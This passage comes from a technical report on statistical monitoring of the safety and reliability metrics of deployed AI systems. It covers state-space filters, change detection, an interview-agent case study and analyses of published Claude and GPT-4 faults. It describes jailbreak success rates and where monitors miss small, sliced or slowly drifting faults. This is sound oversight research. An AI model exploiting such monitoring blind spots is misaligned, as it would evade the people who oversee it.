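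Splitting methods avoid the need for an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, judging by the model's internal signals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each being the probability of moving from one score level to the next. For example, a rate of 1 in 10,000 could be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. In the ideal case, 500 samples per step would estimate the rate with a relative standard deviation of 27%, compared with 224% for 2,000 ordinary samples.

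These methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal signals, so they suit developers and users of open models. They estimate the risk for particular prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. A daily estimate on fixed queries may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in traffic. The estimates would also miss a broken filter or a server fault, because the answers come from a controlled sampling process rather than the live product.

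### Risk scores in place of labels

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a harmless answer from a near miss. If the grader gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 100, the operator can track the average score, or the share of answers above a moderate threshold. Suppose 1% of answers score above 50, and 1 in 100 of those is a real violation. The operator then has 20 near misses a day, as many events as in the running example, and an ordinary DLM works again. If violations and near misses rise together, the operator would see a doubling within about a day.

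But if only the violations double, the expected number of near misses rises from 20 to 20.2 a day, which is too small a change to detect. The operator therefore has to check regularly how the score relates to real violations. For experiments, Dobi and colleagues estimate this relation from a labelled random sample and apply it to much larger logs. Like tracking violations directly, rechecking the relation after an update is slow, because confirming that 1 near miss in 100 is still a violation takes thousands of near misses. Having people review the highest-scoring answers first can speed this up, but it would still miss violations that the grader scores as harmless.

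## A deployed interview agent tracked with a local-level model

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) used a local-level model to track a deployed AI agent. The agent conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. It held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study. The scores measure reliability more than safety, since they mostly concern faults such as slow replies or sound that doesn't match the picture. But tracking them poses the same statistical problem as tracking a safety metric, because the scores are noisy and both the system and its graders change.

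Human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches one to two weeks apart. They scored each recording on a nine-part checklist that included conversation structure, latency and audio quality. The stability index is the average of the nine scores, measured in standard deviations across individual recordings. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session. Half of a batch's reviews took more than about a week to arrive, so even the newest reading was slightly out of date.

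Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. The researchers also had daily counts of support tickets from 5 May onward, as well as the agent's change log, which recorded production releases on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

### Two stages

The first stage is a regression that gives each batch and each reviewer a separate effect:

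xᵢᵣₜ = bₜ + ηᵣ + εᵢᵣₜ.

Here xᵢᵣₜ is reviewer r's score for interview i in batch t, bₜ is the batch effect, ηᵣ is the reviewer's leniency relative to reviewer A, and εᵢᵣₜ is noise. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, the regression can separate a reviewer's strictness from a fortnight of poor interviews. Suppose A and B each score half of a batch, and A's scores average 0.5 while B's average −0.3. If B usually scores 0.8 lower than A, the batch effect is 0.5, whereas the plain average would be 0.1.

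The second stage fits a local-level model to the 14 estimated batch effects. The level changes between batches, rather than overnight as in the running example. Each change has variance WΔₜ, where Δₜ is the number of weeks since the previous batch, so the level can move further over a longer gap. The regression gives the error variance of each batch effect, so W is the only variance left to estimate.

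The regression also gives the covariances of these errors. An error in B's estimated offset shifts all of B's batches in the same direction, so their errors are slightly correlated. Accounting for this correlation lowered the estimated rise in the index only from 0.54 to 0.53 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito estimated W by maximum likelihood and then smoothed the series.

### A rise hidden by a stricter reviewer

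Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A did. Differences between batches explained only 1.4% of the variance in individual scores, and adding reviewer identity as a factor raised this to 16.2%.

The raw average was almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for reviewers, the trend was 0.102 a month, and the smoothed level rose by 0.53 between 29 March and 10 August. Most of the difference between the raw and adjusted results arose after reviewer B joined. From 9 May to 10 August, the adjusted batch effect rose by 0.48, but B's stricter scores lowered the raw average by 0.34, so it rose by only 0.13. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month, which is good evidence that the adjustment did not create the improvement.

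The operator found the rise mainly through the regression, not the smoothing. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the mean of 200 recordings has a variance of about 0.004. The estimated movement of the level over two weeks has a variance of 0.011, which is 2.8 times as large. This ratio gives a gain of 0.78, compared with 0.167 in the running example, so the smoothed line stays close to the batch effects. Smoothing the raw averages instead would have produced a flat line.

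The adjustment assumes that B was equally strict throughout. In the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the gap between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would explain (p = 0.015). The gap was smallest in B's first two batches, so a constant correction puts the level higher than A's own scores would, by about 0.06 on 21 May and 0.13 on 1 June.

The gap between reviewers A and B varied across the checklist, so a single correction for all items would also have been wrong. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. On critical failures, B was more lenient, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches.

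### Critical failures

The rate of critical failures followed a different path from the index. The smoothed rate started at 2.8% in late March, rose to 6.3% in early May and fell to 2.5% by 10 August. Smoothing matters more for this series because a rate of 4% measured on 200 recordings has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The raw batch rates ranged from 0% to 11.1%. The estimated W implies a gain of about 0.6.

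The last batch contained no critical failures, and the firm reported a rate of 0% in its summary. But the batch had only 35 recordings, because the researchers took the data before the reviewers had finished. The usual formula would give this batch a variance of zero, so Zhang and Esposito add half a failure and one recording when they compute it, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The variance still depends on the batch's own failure rate, which tends to bias the smoothed rate downwards.

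Around the release of 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations and the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Each figure compares two batches before the release with two after it, so neither is precise. The release may have fixed common small faults and introduced a rare serious one. Some of the failures may have been in the recordings rather than the interviews. Mismatched sound and picture accounted for 73% of critical failures, and in August an engineer noted a fault that made a second recording overwrite the first when a candidate reconnected.

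### Drift in a few steps

To find out how much the agent's level moved between releases, Zhang and Esposito estimated W again with a very large evolution variance for the three intervals that contained a release. This let the level jump freely across those intervals, so the changes there no longer influenced W. They then did the same for two intervals in late May. The table gives the level's typical weekly movement, which is the square root of W, with 95% intervals in brackets.

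| Intervals in which the level may jump freely | Stability index (standard deviations) | Critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 (0.041 to 0.142) | 0.93 (0.26 to 2.11) |
| Three releases | 0.086 (0.041 to 0.180) | 0.76 (0.19 to 2.02) |
| Three releases and late May | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.151) | 0.67 (0.00 to 2.39) |

Letting the level jump at release dates did not lower the estimate of W for the index, so much of the index's movement came when the change log showed no release. The largest shift, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the previous release. Once the level could jump there too, the estimate fell to zero, which shows that it had mostly reflected a few steps.

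Nobody knows what caused the late-May step. Engineers may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the vendor may have updated the underlying model without changing its name. The candidates also changed, as software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Reviewer A may also have become more lenient when a colleague joined. That would raise A's scores in every later batch, and the adjustment could not separate this effect from an improvement in the agent.

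The estimate of zero is weak evidence that the agent was otherwise stable. Only eight intervals remained, and the upper limit of 0.151 is twice the estimate from the full series. Auger-Méthé and colleagues had trouble estimating such variances even from 100 readings. Freeing the largest movement also lowers the estimated variance in any series, by about 30% on average when the level drifts steadily over ten intervals. The drop here was much larger, so a few steps still seem to describe the index better than steady drift does. Critical failures appear to have moved more gradually, although their remaining drift was not statistically significant either.

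A weekly movement of 0.93 percentage points corresponds to a daily W of 0.93²/7, or 0.12, three times the 0.04 in the running example. The 95% interval for W runs from about 0.01 to 0.64, so an operator could defend using 0.04 or a value several times higher or lower.

### How long an evaluation stays useful

If the reviews stop, uncertainty about the level grows. After h weeks its variance is P + hW, where P is the variance at the last batch. Zhang and Esposito ask when the standard deviation of this forecast reaches D, the size of a change that the firm cares about. Setting P + hW equal to D² gives

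h = (D² − P)/W.

For D they use 0.20, the rise in the index around the April release. With the release dates freed, W is 0.086², or 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply a P of about 0.003. The evaluation therefore stays useful for

(0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074 = 5 weeks.

The 95% interval for W gives a range from 1 to 21 weeks.

Five weeks is a lenient limit because, under the model, there is by then about a one-in-three chance that the true level is more than 0.20 away from the last estimate. An operator who wanted to keep that chance below 5% would need a new evaluation after about one week.

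The formula also assumes steady drift, which the data hardly support. If the model also lets the level jump freely in late May, the estimate of W is zero, which implies that an evaluation never expires, but the upper limit for W implies that it expires in less than two weeks. If the agent instead changes in steps, and the one in late May was the only unlogged step in 21 weeks, there is about a 79% chance of no step in the next five weeks at that average rate. But a rate based on one event is so uncertain that the chance could be anywhere from 27% to 99%.

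How often to evaluate depends on costs as well as drift. Let c be the cost of a batch and κ the weekly cost of each squared unit of error in the estimated level. If sampling error is small, evaluating every h weeks costs an average of

c/h + κWh/2

per week, plus a constant. The first term is the cost of the reviews, and the second is the cost of relying on an ageing estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

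h = √(2c/(κW)).

If the level typically moves twice as far in a week, W is four times as large and the best interval is half as long.

Zhang and Esposito don't know what errors cost the firm, so they don't calculate an optimal evaluation interval. They report that the reviewers cost $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. At that price, and with W at 0.0074, an interval of two weeks would be best if an error of 0.20 in the estimated level cost the firm about $9,700 a week. A firm that would lose much less could evaluate less often.

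### A check against support tickets

Support tickets provide a check that does not depend on the reviewers. Users file tickets about interviews and about technical issues through the same system. From 5 May to 17 September, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. These relative declines agree in direction with the rise in the adjusted index, which the raw average would not have shown.

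The timing fits less well. If the agent improved sharply in late May, complaints should have dropped soon afterwards. But the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets was near a peak at the start of June, and tickets per interview rose in June and July before falling. The record also starts too late to test the April rise in critical failures.

Changes in who applied make the tickets harder to interpret. Referrals made up 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but only 44% of applicants to jobs posted in August. Zhang and Esposito suggest that people without a contact at the firm may complain more readily, in which case the tickets would understate the improvement. They conclude only that the two measures moved in the same direction. They do not credit the evaluations with the improvement, because the firm had no comparable agent without evaluations.

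The checklist also missed some problems. On a test version of the agent, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in May to a low of 3.9 around the end of June, while the stability index hardly moved. A filter applied to the index alone would have shown a steady level throughout. The study is also a preliminary paper about one firm, and it is not an outside evaluation, because micro1's event announcement *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) lists Esposito as the company's chief economist.

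### No published model with cycles

The interview study cannot show whether the agent's behaviour is periodic. Its batches are a week or more apart, which is too infrequent to detect daily or weekly cycles, and five months is too short to detect a yearly one. The only periodic terms are day-of-week effects in the regressions on support tickets.

No published work appears to fit a model with periodic terms to a safety metric of a deployed AI system. Tschisgale and Wulff come closest, but they looked for cycles in GPT-4o's answers to a physics question, not in a safety metric. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues base their alerts on a seven-day moving average, which cancels a fixed weekly cycle without estimating it.

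Even models without cycles are rare in this field. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. The detection methods they list include significance tests, fixed thresholds and language-model graders, but no state-space models, the class that includes DLMs. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, only nine test it in live production. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Kalman filter, similar to the local linear trend model, that estimates the level of an agent's health score and its rate of decline.

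Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fitted a related model to monthly incident rates for self-driving cars. In their hidden Markov model, the state switches between six fixed regimes instead of moving continuously. The data contained 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They concluded that such a model could inform a panel of experts but not by itself determine the state of the risk.

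A safety metric could still change with the date because many systems include the current date in the model's instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports tests in which only this date changed. With dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, a monitor that reads a model's internal activations missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% at the baseline date. Plausible dates had no statistically significant effect on how often models refused safe prompts. An operator can check for this by running part of the probe set with a fixed date and the rest with the current one. If only the results with the current date shift over time, the date is a likely cause.

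## Sudden changes: what they do to the estimates and how to handle them

The interview agent's index moved mainly in a few steps, including an unexplained one in late May. The best-documented faults in a widely used AI system, Anthropic's Claude models, were also abrupt, though they affected the quality of answers rather than safety.

### Faults and product changes at Anthropic

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, dates two more faults to 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, the company changed how it spread requests across its servers. This increased the misrouted share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying fixes on 2 September and finished on 18 September.

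InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other two faults. A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted some answers from two Opus models for about four days and some from Sonnet 4 for about nine. An error in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms and failure rates differed between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

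The harm was also uneven, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it, so some users received many bad answers in a row. During the routing fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

In spring 2026, Anthropic made three product changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code and two related products. The table summarises the dates and causes given in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

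| Change | In effect | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April to 20 April | Users of three models |

These dates mark six steps in quality over 47 days, three down and three back up, each in a different slice of traffic. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to write shorter answers had cut one score by 3%.

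A daily probe set could easily have missed all three changes. None of them affected Anthropic's API, so prompts sent through it would not have revealed them. Single questions sent through Claude Code would still have missed the second change, which showed up only after an hour's pause in a session.

### An early comparison and its prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found much larger changes between two fixed versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. They asked 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled the replies by hand. The share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, the share fell from 78% to 31%. For GPT-3.5, the share answered without a jailbreak rose from 2% to 8%.

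The study became better known for testing whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 identified 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the test gave no evidence that it had lost ability.

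Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "not prime". The March score suggests that the model was doing more than guessing, although some of the non-primes were easy, such as even numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors.

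A safety probe set can have the same flaw. If the right response to every prompt is a refusal, a model that starts refusing everything looks perfectly safe. The operator should include harmless prompts and track refusals of those as a separate series.

### A 3-point step in the running example

Suppose a fault raises the true unsafe rate in the running example from 5% to 8% overnight, and it stays there. The next reading will be, on average, 3 points above its forecast. The forecast has a standard deviation of 1.20 points, so the standardised forecast error will average about 2.5.

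The filter adds one-sixth of each error to its estimate, so the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 0.833 a day. After k readings, the estimate has risen on average by

3(1 − 0.833ᵏ)

points. That is 0.5 points after the first reading, 1.6 after four and 2.2 after seven. The filter takes 13 days to absorb 90% of the step. Meanwhile its stated margin of error stays the same, and for the first six days the average gap is wider than the 0.87 points that the 95% interval allows.

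A short fault looks smaller and longer on the chart than it really was. If the rate returns to 5% after four days, about as long as Anthropic's instruction to write shorter answers was in effect, the estimate peaks at 6.6% just as the fault ends and then takes almost two weeks to come back down.

Smoothing spreads the step backwards as well. In the middle of a long series, a smoothed estimate is a weighted average of readings on both sides. A reading j days away, in either direction, gets the weight

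[A/(2 − A)](1 − A)ʲ,

which is 0.091 × 0.833ʲ in the example. The smoothed level is therefore already 0.5 points too high a week before the step, 0.9 points too high three days before it and 1.4 points too high the day before. The curve takes about 18 days to go from 10% to 90% of the rise. An investigator who trusted it might rule out the release that caused the step, because the metric seems to have been rising for a week beforehand.

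### Telling the model about a release

When the operator knows the date of a release, the simplest remedy is to widen the variance of the level for that one night. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to the state or its uncertainty. Oakley, following West and Harrison, writes it as an extra term in the evolution equation:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ωₜ + ξₜ.

The extra movement ξₜ has mean h and variance U. If the operator doesn't know whether the release will raise or lower the metric, h is zero. The prior variance becomes Rₜ + U, which raises the gain for the next reading and, to a smaller extent, for several after it.

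If releases typically move the metric by about 3 points, U is 9. The prior variance rises from 0.239 to 9.239, and the gain for the first reading is 9.239/(9.239 + 1.19), or 0.89. The table shows the average estimate after a step from 5% to 8%, with V held at 1.19 for simplicity. (At a rate of 8%, V would be 1.84.)

| Readings since the step | No intervention | U = 1 | U = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
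| 2 | 5.9% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.0% |

The intervention makes the estimates somewhat less precise when the release changes nothing. With U at 9, the first estimate after the release has a standard deviation of 1.03 points instead of 0.45, because it depends almost entirely on one day's reading. After six readings the standard deviation is down to 0.50. That seems a small loss for a system with a release every month or two. An operator that changes something every few days would seldom have a precise estimate, and should reserve a large U for the riskier changes.

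The intervention also stops smoothing from spreading the step over earlier nights. Smoothing passes a fraction C/R of a later revision back to the previous night. This fraction is normally 0.83, but on the night of the release it is 0.199/9.239, or 0.02, so the smoothed curve jumps on the right date.

Giving the regression coefficient for a new model version, described earlier, a prior variance of 9 has the same effect on the level. The coefficient also gives the operator a separate estimate of the jump's size.

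An operator with good test results can reset the level instead. Suppose the new version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of 1,600 probe prompts before release. The operator can replace the prior with a normal distribution with mean 7.6% and variance 0.44, plus an allowance for differences between the test system and the live one. The allowance matters because tests can miss problems, as when Anthropic tested its instruction to write shorter answers for several weeks without finding one.

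Only the components that might change need extra variance. A new model version may well shift the level but is unlikely to alter a weekly cycle in what users ask. Oakley recommends adding variance to every component only when the source of the change is completely unknown.

If the operator knows that a reading is wrong, for example because the grader was broken that day, the filter can skip it as it does a missing day. In Oakley's hospital data, a blocked catheter can produce such a reading, a spike in urine output that has no bearing on later hours. If the event might also have changed the system, the operator should skip the reading and increase the variance for the next one.

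Even a sophisticated automatic model needs this information. In *Estimating and Forecasting Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Using Dynamic Linear Models*, Bolstad (1990) forecast quarterly inflation in New Zealand with a model designed to cope with jumps. Its two largest errors came in the quarter when the government introduced a 10% sales tax and in the quarter after. The date of the tax was public, but the model did not include it, so it forecast neither the jump in inflation nor the fall that followed.

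### Detecting a change nobody announced

For changes without a known date, West and Harrison developed a monitor that compares the routine model with an alternative in which large errors are more common. Oakley sets out the calculation. Let e be the standardised forecast error. Under the routine model, e has a standard deviation of 1, and under the alternative it has a standard deviation of k. The Bayes factor is the probability density of e under the routine model divided by its density under the alternative:

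H = k exp[−½e²(1 − 1/k²)].

With k = 3 this becomes

H = 3 exp(−0.444e²).

An error of zero gives H = 3, which favours the routine model. Errors larger than about 1.6 in either direction give H below 1. The 3-point step gives an expected error of 2.5 and H = 0.18, so the reading is more than five times as probable under the alternative.

This reading would barely trigger an alarm at the common limit of 0.2, and would not trigger one at Oakley's stricter limit of e⁻², or 0.135. The two limits correspond to errors of 2.47 and 2.64. If the routine model is correct, chance alone produces an error above the first limit on 1.4% of days, or about five times a year, and above the second about three times a year.

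The actual error on the first day depends on noise, so a monitor with a limit of 0.2 has about a 52% chance of detecting a 3-point step that day. The chance falls to 35% on the second day and 23% on the third, because the filter's errors shrink as it adapts to the new level. Over the three days, the chance of at least one alarm is 76%. A step that the monitor misses in the first week will probably never trigger an alarm. For a 1-point step, the chance of detection on the first day is 5%.

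Several moderately large errors in a row can also be evidence of a change. The monitor multiplies their Bayes factors together but discards any earlier evidence in favour of the routine model:

Lₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Lₜ₋₁).

Errors of 2.0 and 2.2 on consecutive days have factors of 0.51 and 0.35. Neither is below 0.2, but their product is 0.18. Oakley shows why the monitor has to discard favourable evidence. If it kept the evidence from ten good days, each with a factor of 2, their product would be 1,024, and the eleventh day's factor would have to be below 1/1,024 for the total to favour the alternative.

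Under this alternative, the direction of the errors has no effect, so a high reading followed by a low one counts as much as two high ones. An operator who cares only about increases can instead use an alternative in which e has mean h and standard deviation 1, which makes the Bayes factor exp(½h² − he). With h = 2, any error above 2 gives a factor below 0.135, and such an error occurs by chance on 2.3% of days.

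After an alarm, Oakley's procedure drops the suspect reading and widens the variance of the level, so that the next reading has more weight in the estimate. It widens the variance by cutting the discount factor for the level from its normal 0.9 to 0.12 for one step. In the running example, the variance would rise to 0.239/0.12, or 1.99, and the next gain would be 0.63. If a first reading of 8% triggers the alarm and the second is also 8%, the estimate moves to 6.9%, compared with 5.9% without the monitor. If the second reading is 5%, the estimate stays at 5%.

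The monitor also keeps the filter steadier in quiet periods. Sudden changes in the hospital data had pushed Oakley's best discount factor for the level down to 0.8, which made the forecasts needlessly uncertain when little was changing. Adding the monitor let Oakley use 0.9. It also brought predictions of severely low urine output closer to the observed numbers at all five time points checked in a validation group of 2,389 patients. At 24 hours, the model predicted 61 cases and doctors observed 57.

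False alarms increase with the number of series. An operator who monitors 20 independent safety metrics at the limit of 0.2 should expect about two false alarms a week. Underestimating V also makes them more frequent. If the standard deviation of the real forecast errors is 20% above the model's value, the false alarm rate for each metric rises from 1.4% to 4% of days.

### Weighing an outlier against a shift

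The first high reading cannot reveal whether the level has shifted or only that day's result was unusual. A multi-process model keeps both explanations open. Harrison and Stevens introduced the method in 1971. It runs several versions of the DLM side by side, usually one for each of four types of day:

- On an ordinary day, V and W have their normal values.
- On a day with an outlier, V is much larger.
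- On a day with a level shift, the level's evolution variance is much larger.
- On a day with a slope change, the slope's evolution variance is much larger.

The analyst gives each type a prior probability πⱼ. In the example of one patient, Oakley uses 97.5% for no change and 0.83% for each of the other three. For inflation, Bolstad uses 90% for no change, 5% for an outlier, 4% for a level shift and 1% for a slope change. Type j predicts the day's reading with forecast variance Qⱼ, and after a forecast error e its probability is proportional to

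πⱼ × exp(−e²/2Qⱼ)/√Qⱼ.

Suppose the operator in the running example leaves out slope changes and assigns probabilities of 97% to an ordinary day, 2% to an outlier and 1% to a level shift. An outlier adds 9 to V and a shift adds 9 to the variance of the level, so either one raises the forecast variance from 1.43 to 10.43. After a reading of 8%, the probabilities are 85% for an ordinary day, 10% for an outlier and 5% for a shift. The outlier is still exactly twice as probable as the shift because both imply the same spread of values for that day.

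The next reading distinguishes between them. If it is back at 5%, the probability that the level shifted on the first day falls to 1%. If the readings stay at the new level, the probability of a shift rises as follows.

| Readings at the new level | Rise of 3 points | Rise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 28% | 99% |
| 3 | 62% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 81% | Over 99% |

The model's overall estimate is an average over the explanations, weighted by their probabilities. After four readings of 8%, it is about 7.7%, compared with 6.6% from the ordinary filter. The priors matter most at the start. If the operator had set the prior probability of a shift at 5%, as might be sensible on the day of a release, the first reading would have raised that probability to 21%.

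An operator can run the probe set three more times on the same day instead of waiting for more daily readings. This takes 1,200 extra answers and gives at least as much information about the level as three more daily readings would. However, a grader fault that lasted all day would still look like a real shift.

Doctors have less freedom to repeat a measurement. Bolstad recounts an early use of the method in 1983, when Smith and West applied a multi-process model to patients with transplanted kidneys to detect rejection early enough for treatment. Oakley illustrates the method on a patient whose urine output jumped twice. At hour 25, the model gave an outlier the highest probability, and the next reading confirmed it. At hour 71, an outlier was again the most probable explanation, but the next reading showed that the level had risen from about 0.29 to 1.15 millilitres per kilogram. One further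 reading was enough in both cases because the jumps were very large compared with the noise.

Bolstad also adapted the method to proportions and tested it in a simulation that resembles the use of a small probe set. The simulation drew 50 samples of 100 people from a population whose true proportion rose gradually from 35% to 40%, dropped suddenly to 30% and then declined to 25%. The standard deviation of the error was 4.0 percentage points for the raw sample proportions and 3.3 for the model's estimates. The improvement is modest, partly because the sudden drop was only about twice the standard deviation of a single sample's proportion.

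### Too many histories

With four types of day, there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t readings, or more than a billion billion after 30 days. That is too many to track, so the usual method keeps only the 16 combinations of yesterday's and today's types, then merges them into four, one for each possible type today.

Each merged distribution keeps the mean and variance of the group it replaces. If the members have probabilities pᵢ within the group, means mᵢ and variances Cᵢ, then

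m = Σ pᵢmᵢ

C = Σ pᵢ[Cᵢ + (mᵢ − m)²].

Merging loses the shape of the distribution. Two equally probable explanations that put the level at 5% and 8%, each with a variance of 0.2, merge into a normal distribution with a mean of 6.5% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. It peaks at a level that is unlikely under either explanation. The loss is small when one more reading is enough to tell the explanations apart, as with Oakley's patient. For a 3-point rise in the running example, the competing explanations remain plausible for several days, so the operator might keep three or four days of history before merging.

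### Switching and changepoint models

In the multi-process model, a shift lasts until another shift happens to reverse it, and the filter has to estimate the old level again. But engineers usually fix faults, and the metric then returns to roughly its earlier level. A switching model represents this by letting the system move between a normal and a faulty state, with a fixed probability of each change, and it keeps its estimate of the normal level while the fault lasts.

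Suppose a fault adds 3 points, begins on 1% of normal days and ends on 10% of faulty ones, so the average fault lasts ten days. After one reading of 8%, the probability of a fault is 19%, and after two it is 66%. In the multi-process model, the probability of a shift was 28% after two readings. The switching model responds faster because it assumes that the size of the fault is known. A new kind of fault that added only 1 point would look more like the normal state, and the model would treat most of it as drift. Switching models therefore suit operators who have seen the same fault several times.

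A changepoint model instead assumes that the level is constant between jumps, so W is zero except on the day of a jump. If each jump starts a new level unrelated to the last, only the date of the latest jump matters for the current estimate, and after t readings there are t possible dates. The estimate then averages all the readings since that jump. After 30 stable days, its standard deviation is 0.20 points, compared with 0.45 for the filter.

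This model also dates a jump much more precisely than smoothing does. If the readings are 5% up to the jump and 8% afterwards, moving the jump one day from its true date leaves one reading 3 points from the level the model assigns it. That makes the data exp(9/(2 × 1.19)) ≈ 44 times less probable. Noise will sometimes shift the best-fitting date, but usually by no more than a day.

If the level drifts gradually, a changepoint model will either average over the movement or break it into a series of false jumps. An operator who doesn't know whether to expect jumps or gradual drift can keep W small but above zero between jumps, though this makes the estimate less precise in quiet periods.

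### A fault in 1% of the traffic

All these methods work only if the change is visible in the series. If a fault affects a share s of answers and raises their unsafe rate from 5% to q, the overall rate rises by s(q − 5%). The table gives this rise in percentage points for the shares affected in Anthropic's routing fault and for a share of 1%, using invented values of q.

| Share of answers affected | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
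|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 16% | 0.80 | 7.20 | 15.20 |

Suppose the fault affects 1% of answers and makes half of them unsafe. The expected standardised error on the first day is only 0.38, and the chance of an alarm rises from 1.4% to 2%. If the old level were known exactly and never drifted, the operator would need 46 days of readings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But with W at 0.04, the level typically drifts by 1.4 points in that time, three times as much as the fault adds.

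A fault that reaches 16% of answers for one hour is also easy to miss. If half of those answers were unsafe, the rate for that hour would rise by 7.2 points, but the rate measured from an hourly run of 17 prompts has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Averaged over the day, the rise would be 0.3 points.

Such faults are much easier to find if each slice has its own series. Suppose a provider has ten groups of servers, one of which handles 1% of traffic, and sends 40 of its 400 daily prompts to each. A healthy group would give about two unsafe answers a day. If the fault made half of the smallest group's answers unsafe, that group would give about 20. An alarm set at eight or more unsafe answers in a group would almost certainly go off on the first day, and across all ten groups it would give a false alarm about once in 140 days. The provider can still calculate the overall rate by weighting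 each group by its share of traffic. Bolstad proves that estimating the parts and adding them is more precise than tracking the total in all realistic cases, provided the parts follow the same kind of DLM.

The slices have to match the ways the system can fail. For the faults of 2025, the useful slices would have been by model, hardware platform and server group. For those of spring 2026, they would have been by product, settings and whether a session had been idle. Customers usually can't choose which server handles a request, but they can send probes through the same product their users see. Anthropic drew a similar lesson and said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

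A fixed probe set can also help find a small fault when nobody knows which slice it affects. In most sets, some prompts almost never draw an unsafe answer. Suppose 300 of the 400 prompts together produce only one unsafe answer a month. A fault that made half of the answers unsafe in 1% of traffic would add about 1.5 unsafe answers a day among those 300 prompts. The chance of seeing two or more on the first day would be about 45%, whereas a day with two or more would occur only about once in 2,000 days without the fault. The operator can therefore track these prompts as a separate count series, using the methods for rare events, and reread every unsafe answer they produce.

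## Raising an alarm for slow drift

The Bayes-factor monitor flags readings that lie far from their forecasts. Slow drift rarely produces such readings, because the filter moves its forecasts along with the level. The model can therefore forecast well while the system becomes steadily less safe.

### A rise of 0.05 points a day

Suppose the unsafe rate in the running example starts at 5% and rises by b = 0.05 percentage points a day. Let gₜ be the average gap between day t's reading and its forecast. Each day, the filter closes a share A of the gap and the rise adds b, so

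gₜ₊₁ = (1 − A)gₜ + b.

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at g = b/A. With a gain of 0.167, that is 0.05/0.167 = 0.30 points. The forecast has a standard deviation of 1.20 points, so the average standardised error is 0.25. The chance that a day's error exceeds the monitor's usual limit rises from about 1.4% to 1.6%, or roughly one extra alarm a year. After 60 days the unsafe rate is 8%, but the forecast errors are no larger than in the third week.

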